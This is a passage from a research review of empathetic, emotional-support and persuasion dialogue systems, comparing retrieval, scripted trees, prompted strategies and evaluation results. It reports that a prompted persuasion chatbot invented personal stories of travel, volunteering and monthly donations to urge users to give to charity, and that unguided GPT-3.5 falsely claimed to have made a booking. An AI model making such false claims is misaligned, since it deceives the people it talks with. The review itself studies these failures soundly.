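Vetting also checks only the wording of a reply, and a harmless sentence can be a bad reply in context. *Towards Enhancing Health Coaching Dialogue in Low-Resource Settings* (Zhou, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2024) tested a retrieval system that drew on text messages between health coaches and patients. When a patient apologised for missing work because of a "massive migraine headache", the system returned "Check your steps." Any reviewer would have approved that sentence for a coaching service. Empathetic replies were rare in the coaches' messages, so the system had few to retrieve. Zhou and colleagues' own system had a separate generator, trained on EmpatheticDialogues, that could write a reply for whichever component of EPITOME was requested. When asked for an emotional reaction, it produced "Oh no, I hope you are okay."

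Retrieval came last on all four automatic measures, including fluency, even though people had written its replies. Its low fluency score is weak evidence against it, because the measure rewards text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, and this favours machine-written replies. The replies' poor fit to the conversation is a more serious problem.

### Prompted models in 2023

Generated replies improved much faster than the fit of retrieved replies. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qian, Zhang and Liu, 2023) compared earlier generators with ChatGPT, which had five sample conversations in its prompt. Three annotators rated replies to 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored 4.64 for empathy, BlenderBot (a general chatbot from Facebook) scored 3.89, and the four systems designed for empathetic dialogue all scored 3.08 or lower.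 In direct comparisons with CASE, one of those four, annotators found ChatGPT more empathetic in 92.7% of cases and less empathetic in 1.3%.

The size of the change depended on the automatic metric. Distinct-2 rose from 3.26% for CASE to 18.29% for ChatGPT, while BLEU-2, which measures overlap with the human listener's wording, barely moved, from 7.90 to 7.85. Annotators' preferences evidently had little to do with how closely a reply resembled the original. ChatGPT's score of 4.64 also can't be compared with the 4.19 that human listeners got in the original study. Qian and colleagues observe that the older systems scored lower than in previous work, and suggest that ChatGPT's replies had raised the annotators' standards.

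Unlike their comparison, Loh and Raamkumar's included a retrieval system. They gave the opening messages of 2,545 test conversations to the original retrieval model, three specialised generators and five large language models. The large language models also received a short prompt to listen with empathy. Classifiers based on EPITOME then marked whether each reply contained each component, counting weak and strong forms alike.

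| Source of the reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listener | 14.0% | 59.6% | 24.7% |
| Retrieval | 24.9% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.9% | 62.3% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 82.2% | 26.7% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 58.5% | 21.7% | 53.2% |

GPT-4 offered an interpretation about twice as often as the retrieval system but asked exploratory questions no more often. PaLM 2, given the same prompt, mostly expressed emotional reactions and asked questions. The prompt requested empathy only in general terms, so each model's implicit policy determined which behaviours it used. As a group, the language models significantly outperformed the two baselines, retrieval and human replies, only on emotional reactions.

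The human replies had the fewest emotional reactions, although raters in the original study had rated them above every system's replies. Counting components is therefore a poor way to judge quality, and it probably favours long replies, which have room for more of them. In one conversation, the speaker could not wait for their wife to return after two months in Germany. GPT-4 replied with four sentences about how hard the separation must be, how the couple kept in touch and how they might celebrate. The retrieval system returned "When will she be returning?", which fits well. One of the specialised generators produced "germany is a beautiful place".

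This comparison was on nearly equal terms, since the same classifiers evaluated every system's replies to the same messages. But it had no human raters, covered only first replies, and compared a 2018 retrieval model with language models long since surpassed. It doesn't show how a retrieval system with modern encoders and a carefully vetted store of replies would compare with a 2026 language model.

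### Retrieval as a helper

Retrieval has meanwhile found another use, which is to supply material to a generator. Qian and colleagues searched the training conversations for those most similar to the current one and put them into ChatGPT's prompt as examples. An encoder turned each conversation into a vector of 768 numbers, and the program compared two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

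similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The search compares the current conversation with stored ones. The model still writes its own reply, so an imperfect match does less harm than it would if the user saw the stored reply.

Distinct-2, a measure of how varied the wording is, rose from 17.12 with no examples to 19.26 with similar ones. Five random examples raised it to 18.29, so a little over half the gain needed no search. Annotators saw almost no difference in empathy, preferring the version with similar examples in 26.3% of cases and plain ChatGPT in 25.3%. Empathy improved much more when the researchers had ChatGPT guess the user's emotion and situation before replying, a version that won by 59.3% to 17.3%. This version also lowered Distinct-2 to 16.90, so more varied wording was not a sign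 of a more empathetic reply.

Retrieval can also supply content. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022) wanted to help people see that their opponents had good reasons for their views, even if they didn't change their own. The topics were veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccination. Participants rated their opponents' reasons on a seven-point scale before and after a chat. One chatbot retrieved passages from Wikipedia and wrote its replies from them. The other retrieved arguments from Kialo, a debating site, and was further trained on conversations in which hired students posed as a chatbot and used the same arguments.

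The students edited about 75% of the arguments they selected, and only 21% of their selections came from the search program's top ten suggestions. Even material on the right topic seldom fitted a conversation as it stood. Their edits gave the argument chatbot examples of how to adapt a retrieved text. It also learned when to leave the argument out, by mixing two predictions for each word:

p(word) = g · p(word | conversation) + (1 − g) · p(word | conversation, argument)

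Training pushed g towards 0 where a student had used an argument and towards 1 elsewhere. If g is 0.25 and a word has a probability of 0.1 without the argument and 0.3 with it, its final probability is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25. The chatbot still relied heavily on arguments and asked fewer questions than the students did.

| Conversation partner | Change in "good reasons" | Engaging (1–7) | Clear (1–7) |
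|---|---|---|---|
| Student posing as a chatbot | +0.35 | 6.02 | 6.32 |
| Argument chatbot | +0.22 | 5.09 | 5.28 |
| Wikipedia chatbot | +0.23 | 4.57 | 4.66 |
| Chatbot discussing holidays | +0.08 | 4.02 | 3.92 |

The two retrieval chatbots opened minds about equally, but only the students did significantly better than the chat about holidays, so it is unclear whether either chatbot had a real effect. The argument chatbot was significantly more engaging and clearer than the other. Its extra training may explain part of this difference, because Farag and colleagues changed the training and the source of content at the same time.

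The Wikipedia chatbot made errors despite retrieving from an encyclopedia. When asked to discuss Covid-19 vaccination, it replied that it knew nothing about Covid-19, recommended vaccines for typhoid and shingles, and described shingles as the common cold. The participant in that chat still thought better of the other side's reasons afterward. In the students' conversations, too, how engaging people found the chat was practically uncorrelated with how much their ratings changed (−0.01).

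### Learning a listener's stance from emoji

EmpatheticDialogues has no label for how a reply takes up the speaker's message. Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, added one with the help of emoji. Four language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each chose one of 136 emoji for every message in the dataset and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The emoji stand for attitudes such as sympathy, celebration or hesitation, and the finished system does not need them as input. It works as follows:

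1. A program combines the four votes for each message, weighted by confidence. If two models choose a hug with confidence 5 and 4, one chooses a worried face with 4 and one a crying face with 3, the shares are 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16.
2. It groups the emoji into nine unnamed regions, according to the contexts in which they occur and how often the models choose them for the same message.
3. A predictor reads the conversation and estimates the share q(k) of each region k in the reply that should come next. The control vector is the weighted average v = Σₖ q(k) · μₖ, where μₖ is the typical vector for region k.
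4. A small network turns v into eight vectors that go in front of the conversation, and an unmodified language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, writes four candidate replies. The program keeps the one whose estimated stance is closest to the prediction.

The third step is a learned policy and the fourth is realisation. A soft mixture suits the task because people disagree about stance. When three people chose emoji for 120 messages, they never all chose the same one for a message. Grouping the emoji into regions raised the overlap between the human and model votes from 0.449 to 0.670.

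Twenty annotators compared EmoStance with seven other systems in 800 blind judgments. All the systems ran on the same Mistral model, which is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and none of the seven simply returned stored replies. The systems also received the speaker's written description of the situation, which Rashkin and colleagues did not give to theirs. The percentages below exclude ties and cases where both replies were bad.

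| Rival | EmoStance preferred |
|---|---|
| Mistral with no control | 54.4% |
| Mistral with a written prompt for empathy | 56.5% |
| Mistral fine-tuned on the dataset | 62.6% |
| EmPO-DPO, trained on preferred replies | 58.1% |
| APTNESS, an earlier empathy system | 73.5% |
| CASE | 78.4% |
| Sibyl, which adds commonsense inferences | 42.6% |

Only the wins over APTNESS and CASE remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the emoji method to a written prompt, which takes a minute to write. EmoStance did best on using the details of the conversation (75.9% across all comparisons) and on making the speaker feel responded to (73.5%). Its lead in naturalness was inconclusive.

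A rule-based check also flagged 41.9% of EmoStance's replies as generic, against 0.6% for the prompted model. The check counts any reply of up to four tokens as generic, so it partly penalises brevity, but Jin and colleagues accept that EmoStance sometimes falls back on safe, formulaic phrases. Annotators preferred the full system to one with the control vector set to zero by 85.7% to 14.3%, which shows how much the system depends on the vector. It did much less well against the unmodified Mistral model. Generating and ranking four candidates also made each reply take four times as long.

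## The Chirpy Cardinal chatbot, which joined hand-written dialogue to generation

The Chirpy Cardinal chatbot combined hand-written rules, retrieved facts and generated text. Stanford University built it for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams make chatbots for casual conversation. Alexa customers in the United States could say "let's chat", talk to a randomly chosen entrant for as long as they liked, and then rate it from 1 to 5. Stanford built three versions, for the contests that ended in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

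Chatbots of this kind mostly relied on dialogue trees, which are hand-written plans of a conversation. Each node holds something for the chatbot to say, and each branch leads to the next node for one kind of answer. In a tree about music, the chatbot might ask for the user's favourite song and follow a different branch depending on whether it recognises the title. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the first version of Chirpy Cardinal explains that developers can read such a tree, direct the conversation and keep it consistent. But an unexpected answer can send the chatbot down the wrong branch, where its replies become absurd. Text generation handles such answers better but was considered too unreliable for the public. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) points out that none of the top three chatbots in the previous contest used it.

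### The first version and its errors

The first Chirpy had a separate module for each kind of conversation. The music module was entirely scripted. The Wikipedia module retrieved a sentence and had a neural model rephrase it to suit the conversation. The Neural Chat module discussed people's feelings and daily lives, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on the listeners' replies in EmpatheticDialogues.

Neural Chat opened with a scripted question, such as "What do you like to do to relax?" On each later turn, the model wrote 20 candidate replies. The program discarded repetitive ones and kept the longest that contained a question. If fewer than a third of the candidates contained a question, the program treated this as a sign that the model was no longer working well and handed over to another module. These discussions averaged only 2.75 messages from the chatbot, because longer ones tended to deteriorate.

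In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (2021), Abigail See, who had led the PersonaChat experiment, and Christopher Manning counted the errors in 100 randomly chosen Neural Chat replies. They also gave separate figures for the 69 cases in which the user had spoken clearly and had not already complained.

| Error in the reply | All 100 | The 69 clear cases |
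|---|---|---|
| Ignored what the user said | 20% | 14.5% |
| Referred to something nobody had mentioned | 17% | 10.1% |
| Made a false or strange assumption | 15% | 17.4% |
| Asked for information already given | 12% | 15.9% |
| Made no clear sense | 12% | 7.2% |
| Repeated an earlier message | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insulted someone | 1% | 1.4% |
| At least one of these | 53% | 46.4% |

Background noise and faulty speech recognition therefore explain only some of the errors. In See and Manning's example of a false assumption, a user says that a cat has thrown up on the couch, and the chatbot asks, "did you get a new cat?"

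Users complained immediately after only 8 of the 53 faulty replies, so complaints are a poor guide to how often a chatbot goes wrong. Some users patiently explained things to it, such as what cleaning a room involves. Complaints were still useful for training a model to predict them, which See and Manning used to choose among the 20 candidate replies. An annotator preferred the model's choice to a random candidate in 46.3% of cases and preferred the random one in 35.6%.

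The first version finished second, with an average rating of 3.6, but its GPT-2 generators "often provided an inconsistent user experience", according to *Neural, Neural Everywhere*, the 2021 report on the second version by Chi, Chiam and colleagues. The quality of the replies varied during a conversation, and abrupt jumps between modules gave users a feeling of whiplash.

### One turn of the 2021 system

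The 2021 report includes a sample dialogue, written by the team to protect users' privacy, about fish and chips. The chatbot has just mentioned that the dish dates from around the 16th century, and the user answers, "wow that's a long time". The program then goes through these steps:

1. Alexa turns the speech into text, and the program loads its record of the conversation. It also requests a reply from the neural model straight away, in case a module needs one, because this is the slowest step.
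2. Annotation programs analyse the message in parallel, generally within 200 milliseconds. They label its grammar and sentiment, check whether it is a question, and link any names to a list of 171,961 Wikipedia entries. Hand-written patterns look for requests to change the subject, such as "can we talk about". This message contains neither a name nor a request.
3. The entity tracker updates the current topic, a list of topics the user has mentioned but not yet discussed, and a list of topics the user has rejected.
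4. The modules, called response generators, run in parallel. The module that spoke last takes precedence. If it has a continuation, the program uses it without waiting for the others. If the user has asked for a new subject, or the last module has handed over, each module can offer an opening, and the one with the highest priority wins. Here the food module continues with "It really is" and thanks the user for recommending the dish.
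5. The food module has now reached the end of its tree, so the program asks the modules for a closing prompt to start a new topic. The transition module looks up the Wikipedia page on fish and chips and picks one of the pages it links to, favouring those with many readers. It takes the sentence containing the link, which describes the dish as a common take-away in the United Kingdom, and asks whether the user would like to talk about that country.
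6. The program joins the reply and the prompt, saves its record and sends the text to Alexa to read aloud.

The policy was a set of hand-written priorities, which applied whether a person or a model had written the reply. In the first version, every module proposed a reply on every turn, and the one with the highest priority was used. Later, giving precedence to the module already speaking made the conversation steadier. The transition module's prompts to the user were less successful. Users gave an engaged response to 40.5% of them, gave a negative or uninterested response to 49.2%, and tried to end the chat after the rest.

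### Three ways of using generated text

The simplest way was to write the opening of a reply by hand and have the model finish it. If the opening consists of k words, the model draws the rest from

p(yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

The model generates text word by word as usual, but starts partway through the reply, after a hand-written opening. A second paper, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), gives an example from the food module. The opening was "A hoagie is a great choice! I especially love", and the model added "mine with a little cheese and bacon!" The module for personal problems used openings such as "That sounds frustrating. I hope that", which the model completed with "she feels better soon." The opening guarantees some sympathy, but the model can still complete it badly.

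In the second method, infilling, the model filled the gaps in a hand-written template with facts from a retrieved text. One template for actors was "I love how [actor] acted in [film], especially their ___". For Keanu Reeves, the model filled in *The Matrix* and "ability to freeze time". Ordinary slot-filling needs a database with a column for each gap, whereas this method needs only a few sentences of prose. The program chose templates by the type of topic and matched each to a three-sentence passage from Wikipedia. The model that filled the gaps was small, and the team had trained it on 4,286 examples, all but 143 of them made with GPT-3.

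A program then ranked the completed sentences by

score = r − 0.25 · L

where r is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well Reddit users would receive the sentence, and L is the average negative log-probability of its words, which is high for awkward sentences. With invented numbers, a dull but fluent sentence with r = 0.5 and L = 1.6 scores 0.10, and a livelier one with r = 0.7 and L = 2.2 scores 0.15 and wins. Chi and colleagues admit that adding a probability to a log-probability is not mathematically sound, but found that it worked well. They left human evaluation of infilling for later. Their own examples are uneven, and one declares a liking for Adele "because she is so critically acclaimed."

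The third way was free neural chat. A smaller, faster copy of BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot from the previous section, replaced the old GPT-2 model. When the chatbot asked about favourite pizza toppings and the user answered "Pepperoni", the GPT-2 model replied, "Oh yea I love that pizza too. I don't like too much other toppings." The new model approved of the choice, asked which cheese the user liked best and said its own favourite was mozzarella.

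Even this module needed rules. The model's training conversations were short, so it tended to say goodbye after seven turns, and the program stopped it after five. It asked too many questions, often on unrelated subjects, so the program deleted most of them. It also said it had a large family or had walked on the beach, and during the pandemic it talked about eating in packed restaurants. The team blocked such phrases with a hand-made list.

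### What the ratings and response times showed

The second version finished second of nine, with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5. The first version had scored 3.6, so there is no sign that the rebuild made users happier overall, although the two contests had different users.

Scripted modules did better within the 2021 system. Conversations had an average rating of 3.64 when the food module handled the second turn and 3.49 when Neural Chat did. Chi and colleagues concluded that structured templates still beat neural generation over long sequences. But the comparison was not randomised. The food module took over when someone named a food, so it tended to get users who had given a helpful answer. The team did choose the opening question at random for a time. Conversations averaged 3.49 when that question was about food and 3.43 when it was not, with about 1,400 conversations in each group.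 That gap of 0.06 could easily be chance if ratings varied as much as they did on one topic in 2023, where the spread was 1.33 points.

A regression of ratings on the share of turns from each module has a similar weakness. The food, music, sports, films, Wikipedia and aliens modules all had significant positive associations with ratings. But the aliens module, a hand-written five-part monologue about life on other planets, usually appeared after about 27 turns. The average conversation lasted 20.4 turns, so most users who reached the module were probably already enjoying the conversation. The good result for the Wikipedia module, which mixed templates with generation, encouraged the team to try more hybrids.

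The evidence on speed is clearer. A scripted module often answered in under 700 milliseconds, while the neural model alone took just under a second on average and up to two seconds. People in conversation usually reply within a second, and the team had found that faster responses improved ratings. The largest BlenderBot model reportedly took up to 30 seconds per reply, which would have been too slow for spoken conversation.

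### Writing the dialogue tree in advance

By 2023, ChatGPT had made fluent generation commonplace, yet the third version relied on dialogue trees even more. Chi, Kim and colleagues, in *Dialogue Distillery*, gave five reasons for not handing the conversation to a language model:

- It makes up facts and contradicts itself.
- It is hard to steer away from unwanted topics.
- It can produce offensive text even when the user has said nothing offensive.
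- It is slow.
- Developers cannot easily find and repair a single fault in it.

A dialogue tree takes a lot of work to write, so the team used a tool called Goldfinch to have language models write most of it before any user arrived. For a given question, GPT-3 played users of different ages, interests and moods and produced about 200 answers. The program grouped similar answers, GPT-3 wrote several replies for each group, and the program kept the most frequent. This typically added about 50 branches. ChatGPT then wrote a follow-up question for each branch. In the sample conversation, a user who likes visiting the Guggenheim in New York gets a reply that would fit any art museum.

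As with a store of retrieved replies, developers could read, edit or delete every hand-written reply before it went live. But a dialogue tree grows quickly. With 50 branches per question, two turns need 2,500 replies and three need 125,000. The team usually stopped after two scripted questions, let a neural model take the next turn, and switched off branches that few users reached. The finished system had 2,859 nodes.

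Conversations that reached Goldfinch's general nodes on places and relaxation averaged 3.59, compared with 3.24 for the rest. The team did not assign users to these nodes at random, so differences between users may explain some of the gap. GPT-3.5 also preferred the generated conversations about places to the earlier hand-written ones, but a closely related model had written the generated ones. One user, however, described the chat as a "question and answer session" run by the bot. According to Chi and colleagues, too much scripted dialogue made the conversation jerky, while too much neural dialogue made it drift.

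For turns the tree did not cover, the team tried to hide the time it took to generate a reply. A model with 40 billion parameters needed up to four seconds for a short reply, but Alexa took several seconds to read each message aloud, and the user took a few more to answer. A tool called Kingfisher used this time to predict the user's next message and prepare replies, so a reply was ready at once if the prediction was right. On a test set of short user messages, the predictions were right 25% of the time, compared with 15% for always predicting "yes" or "yeah".

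### Newer models inside a script

Two studies from 2026 suggest that control is still a good reason to use a script. Speed is now a reason to choose a small model, and the argument about maintenance has partly reversed. Neither study compared how often freely generated and scripted replies were false or offensive.

The larger system telephones businesses to check details such as opening hours for Baidu Maps, a Chinese map service. An older version had separate components for understanding, deciding and speaking. Mistakes accumulated from one component to the next and the system was hard to maintain, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuIVRS-2*, replaced the components with one small language model. They kept the old script as a finite state machine, a list of conversation stages with the permitted moves between them. At each turn the model receives the conversation and the replies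 the script allows, reasons briefly about what the other person wants, and picks a reply. It can pick the wrong one, but it can't say anything the script doesn't allow.

The team compared systems on single turns from past calls.

| System | Consistency rate |
|---|---|
| Older modular system | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.2% |
| Small model, writing its own reply | 60.8% |
| Small model, choosing a reply | 68.4% |
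| Small model, choosing, without the reasoning step | 39.0% |
| Final system, after further rounds of training | 77.2% |

The most direct evidence for the script comes from the two small models that either wrote or chose a reply, since choosing raised the score by almost eight points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had no training on these calls, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026. In use, the final system handled 400,000 calls a day and completed its task in 83.9% of them, four percentage points more than its predecessor. It responded in 130 milliseconds, within the limit of about 200 that the team thought necessary to keep people from hanging up. A language model can therefore be fast enough for phone calls if it is small.

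A script can also leave the wording to the model. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (*Structure Matters*, 2026) built three therapy chatbots on GPT-4o and randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of them for eight days. The first chatbot followed a script of 12 stages, from greeting to exercises to farewell, but worded its own replies within each stage. A language model judged when the user had said enough to move on. The second had the same instructions in one long prompt, and the third had no therapeutic script.

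Participants rated the staged chatbot 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.04 for the single prompt and 3.21 for the unscripted model. One likely reason is that its messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 and 635 for the others. The staged version also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user, so the script may not explain all of the difference. The chatbots did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or empathy, though the unscripted one had the highest average for empathy.

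An earlier psychotherapy study, *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024), likewise found that language models guided by experts' scripts outperformed both rule-based chatbots and unscripted models. A randomised trial of the rule-based chatbot Woebot, covered later, compares rules and generation directly. But users can still notice a script when the wording is fluent. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), some participants valued the structured questions, while one called the chat "not human" and another was annoyed at being asked questions they had already answered.

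## Prompting for a named strategy in emotional support and persuasion

A designer can avoid writing a full script by naming a strategy for the next reply, such as paraphrasing what the person said, and leaving the wording to a language model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, tested whether one plain sentence in the prompt is enough to make the model follow the strategy. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on conversations labelled by strategy, which is a form of conditional training.

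### Two sets of labelled conversations

The emotional support conversations came from ESConv, a dataset introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). According to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), help-seekers first completed a survey about their problem and emotions, then chatted with a supporter and gave feedback during and after the conversation. The supporters were crowdworkers who had learned to explore the problem, then comfort the person, then help them act. Each of their messages has one of eight labels: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience), affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and others.

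These labels describe what trained peers did, and a professional would not always do the same. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that self-disclosure is common in peer support but that professional counselling norms discourage it.

In the other dataset, PersuasionForGood, one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. It has 300 labelled conversations and ten persuasive strategies, including a logical appeal, a personal story and "foot-in-the-door", which means starting with a small request to make a larger one easier to accept.

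### Writing the strategies into the prompt

Chen and colleagues' prompt begins with some background. For emotional support, this is the person's emotion, type of problem and situation, taken from the survey. The conversation so far comes next, and a sentence before each of the system's earlier turns names the strategy that turn used. The prompt ends with the sentence for the strategy wanted now and a cue for the system to speak. For the driving-test message from the first section, such a prompt could read as follows, with the strategy sentences in italics and the speaker labels written out as words:

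> The Patient is sad about failing a driving test for the second time. The Patient says, "I failed my driving test again." *The Therapist asks the Patient to say more about what happened.* The Therapist says, "What happened this time?" The Patient says, "I pulled out in front of a van. I'm so embarrassed." *The Therapist acknowledges the Patient's feelings by paraphrasing their situation.* The Therapist says,

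The model continues from there, perhaps with "So one moment at a junction undid all that practice, and now you feel embarrassed about it." Each strategy sentence describes the message after it, so the earlier turns also serve as examples. To get advice instead, the designer changes only the last strategy sentence. Writing one sentence per strategy is far less work than labelling thousands of messages.

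The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022. Early trials with GPT-J, a much smaller model, gave far more variable results.

### Ratings of single replies

For the first test, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 human replies from the datasets. They gave the prompted model and a fine-tuned one the conversation before each reply and the reply's strategy label, and each model wrote its own version. The fine-tuned model for emotional support was a version of BlenderBot, and the one for persuasion came from an existing system, RAP. Crowdworkers saw the replies in pairs, judged whether each one carried out the strategy, and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

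| Task and measure | Fine-tuned | Human | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: control accuracy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Emotional support: coherence | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Emotional support: engagingness | 3.55 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Persuasion: control accuracy | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Persuasion: coherence | 3.66 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Persuasion: engagingness | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.69 |

Prompting had significantly higher control accuracy than fine-tuning on emotional support. No other difference in control accuracy was significant, including prompting's lead over the human replies on both tasks. Prompted replies were significantly more engaging than both the fine-tuned and human replies on emotional support, and significantly more coherent than both on persuasion. But when crowdworkers compared emotional support replies directly, they preferred the prompted reply to the fine-tuned one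 only 52% of the time. Prompting therefore seems to have matched fine-tuning or done slightly better, with no training on labelled conversations.

In principle, the human replies should score 1.0, because the label is supposed to record the strategy each reply used. A score of 0.85 means that the crowdworkers disagreed with the dataset's label about 15% of the time. In 17 comparisons on emotional support, they judged that the human reply did not match its own label, and in 13 of those they judged that the prompted reply did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which they say are subjective and sometimes wrong. Another reason is probably that people often do several things in one message, while the model was explicitly told which strategy to use and could produce a clear example of it. The result shows that the prompted replies were at least as easy to recognise as examples of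 the strategy, but not that they gave better support.

The human replies in ESConv are also a low standard for quality. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark built on ESConv conversations, compared the original replies with new ones by 12 people and 16 language models. The original replies ranked last of 18 entries on its leaderboard, behind Llama 3.1 70B, while the best of the new human writers ranked ninth. Chen and colleagues did not expect the model to outperform expert therapists.

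### Persuading people in a live chat

The second test used whole conversations and covered only persuasion. Chen and colleagues decided against a live test of emotional support because participants would have had to invent a problem or disclose a real one. They took RAP, which follows a fixed order of persuasive strategies, and replaced its fine-tuned text generator with the prompted model. RAP also used a separate chatbot to respond to what the user had just said. The new version instead added a few words to the prompt, asking the persuader to acknowledge the other person's response first.

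In a randomized comparison, 52 crowdworkers chatted with the original chatbot and 48 with the prompted one. They then rated 14 statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Statement about the chatbot | Original RAP | Prompted | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is competent | 3.81 | 4.21 | Yes |
| Is warm | 3.56 | 4.04 | Yes |
| Is convincing | 3.77 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Is a strong reason for donating | 3.60 | 4.19 | Yes |
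| Is persuasive | 3.83 | 4.06 | No |
| Increased my intent to donate | 4.00 | 4.15 | No |

The prompted chatbot made a better impression, but the evidence that it made people more willing to donate is weak. One participant agreed that its replies were natural, coherent and consistent, but did not find it persuasive. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the strategy may need to suit the individual.

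Some strategies also led the chatbot to say things that could not be true. After a user asked about Brazil, it said it had travelled there the year before and volunteered with the charity. In other chats it said it donated to charities every month. The chatbot was following its prompts, which included an instruction to tell a personal story for one strategy and to talk about its own donations for another. Chirpy Cardinal's developers had blocked similar inventions with a list of phrases. False claims like these still count as successes when measuring control accuracy, so developers have to check honesty separately.

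### The same model with and without guidance

Chen and colleagues did not test their model without the strategy sentences, so we can't tell from their results how much the sentences contributed. Wagner and Ultes (2024), in *On the Controllability of Large Language Models for Dialogue Interaction*, compared guided and unguided prompts on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. The guided prompt named the next action and the facts it needed, for example informing the user about Royal Spice, a restaurant in the north. The unguided prompt contained the whole database for that service and a request to phrase the next response.

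A classifier then checked whether each of 3,630 replies performed the same action as the human operator's. GPT-3.5 did so in 58% of cases with guidance and 35% without. For Llama 3, the figures were 45% and 23%. In one example, the operator had told the user that no booking was possible for Tuesday. The unguided GPT-3.5 said it had booked the room, while the guided version said that nothing was available.

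The classifier was only 75% accurate on human replies, so even perfect control would probably have scored about 75%. Unlike the unguided prompt, the guided one both named the action and selected the relevant facts. Unguided Llama 3 produced gibberish for restaurants, which Wagner and Ultes attribute to the model's failure to infer what they wanted. The gain of roughly 22 points therefore shows the value of a separate controller that supplies both the action and the facts, but how much of the gain came from naming the action is unknown.

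For emotional support, naming the right strategy in the prompt improved ChatGPT's replies only slightly. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people rated the replies for how satisfied the help-seeker would be. The average was 3.94 out of 5 with no strategy, 3.92 with a random one, 4.00 when ChatGPT chose its own and 4.06 with the human supporter's strategy.

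### The strategies models choose for themselves

Chen and colleagues took the strategies from the dataset's labels in one test and from RAP's fixed order in the other. Kang and colleagues instead had models choose a strategy themselves before replying, at 4,833 points in ESConv conversations.

| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
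| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 32.0% |
| Suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

GPT-4 reassured people more than three times as often as the human supporters did and almost never asked a question. It chose the same strategy as the human supporter 22.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random choice. Several strategies can be reasonable at the same moment, so not every mismatch is a mistake, but the overall imbalance is harder to justify. LLaMA2 was more balanced, perhaps partly because its prompt included two examples and GPT-4's had none.

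Kang and colleagues call this preference bias. To measure it, they treat each mismatch as a contest between two strategies. If the model picks reassurance where the human asked a question, reassurance beats question. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from their wins and losses, then gives each strategy i a strength pᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the contests and rescales them to an average of 1. Suppose there are only two strategies, and reassurance wins 30 contests and question wins 10. Reassurance should then win three quarters of the time, which gives strengths of 1.5 and 0.5. The preference bias B is the standard deviation of the strengths over all N strategies:

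B = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² / N )

In the two-strategy example, B is 0.5. With ESConv's eight strategies, B ranges from 0, when all have equal strength, to √7 (about 2.65), when one has all the strength. GPT-4's strengths, which include 4.26 for reassurance and 0.11 for questions, give a B of about 1.35, and LLaMA2's give 0.47. Correct choices cancel out of the calculation, so B measures only how strongly the wrong choices favor some strategies over others. A model with a low B can still usually choose the wrong strategy.

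Having ChatGPT revise its own reply raised the bias from 1.38 to 1.60. Putting four examples in the prompt lowered it to 0.82. A strategy planner worked best. This was a separate small model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the next strategy and pass it to ChatGPT. It reduced the bias to 0.36, and the share of replies that raters scored below 3 out of 5 fell from 16.7% to 8.0%. When ChatGPT was given the human supporter's strategy, 3.8% of replies still scored that low, so some failures came from how ChatGPT carried out the strategy and not from the choice of strategy.

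The imbalance persists in newer models. HEART classified replies by 15 strategies and compared how often writers used their most and least common ones. The gap was 60 percentage points for people and between 71 and 80 for four families of models, including GPT and Claude. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. Human raters still preferred the models' replies in 46.8% of comparisons and people's in 35.8%. Raters judged one reply at a time, which favours strategies that sound kind in any context and hides how repetitive they would be over a conversation.

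### Rewarding a better choice

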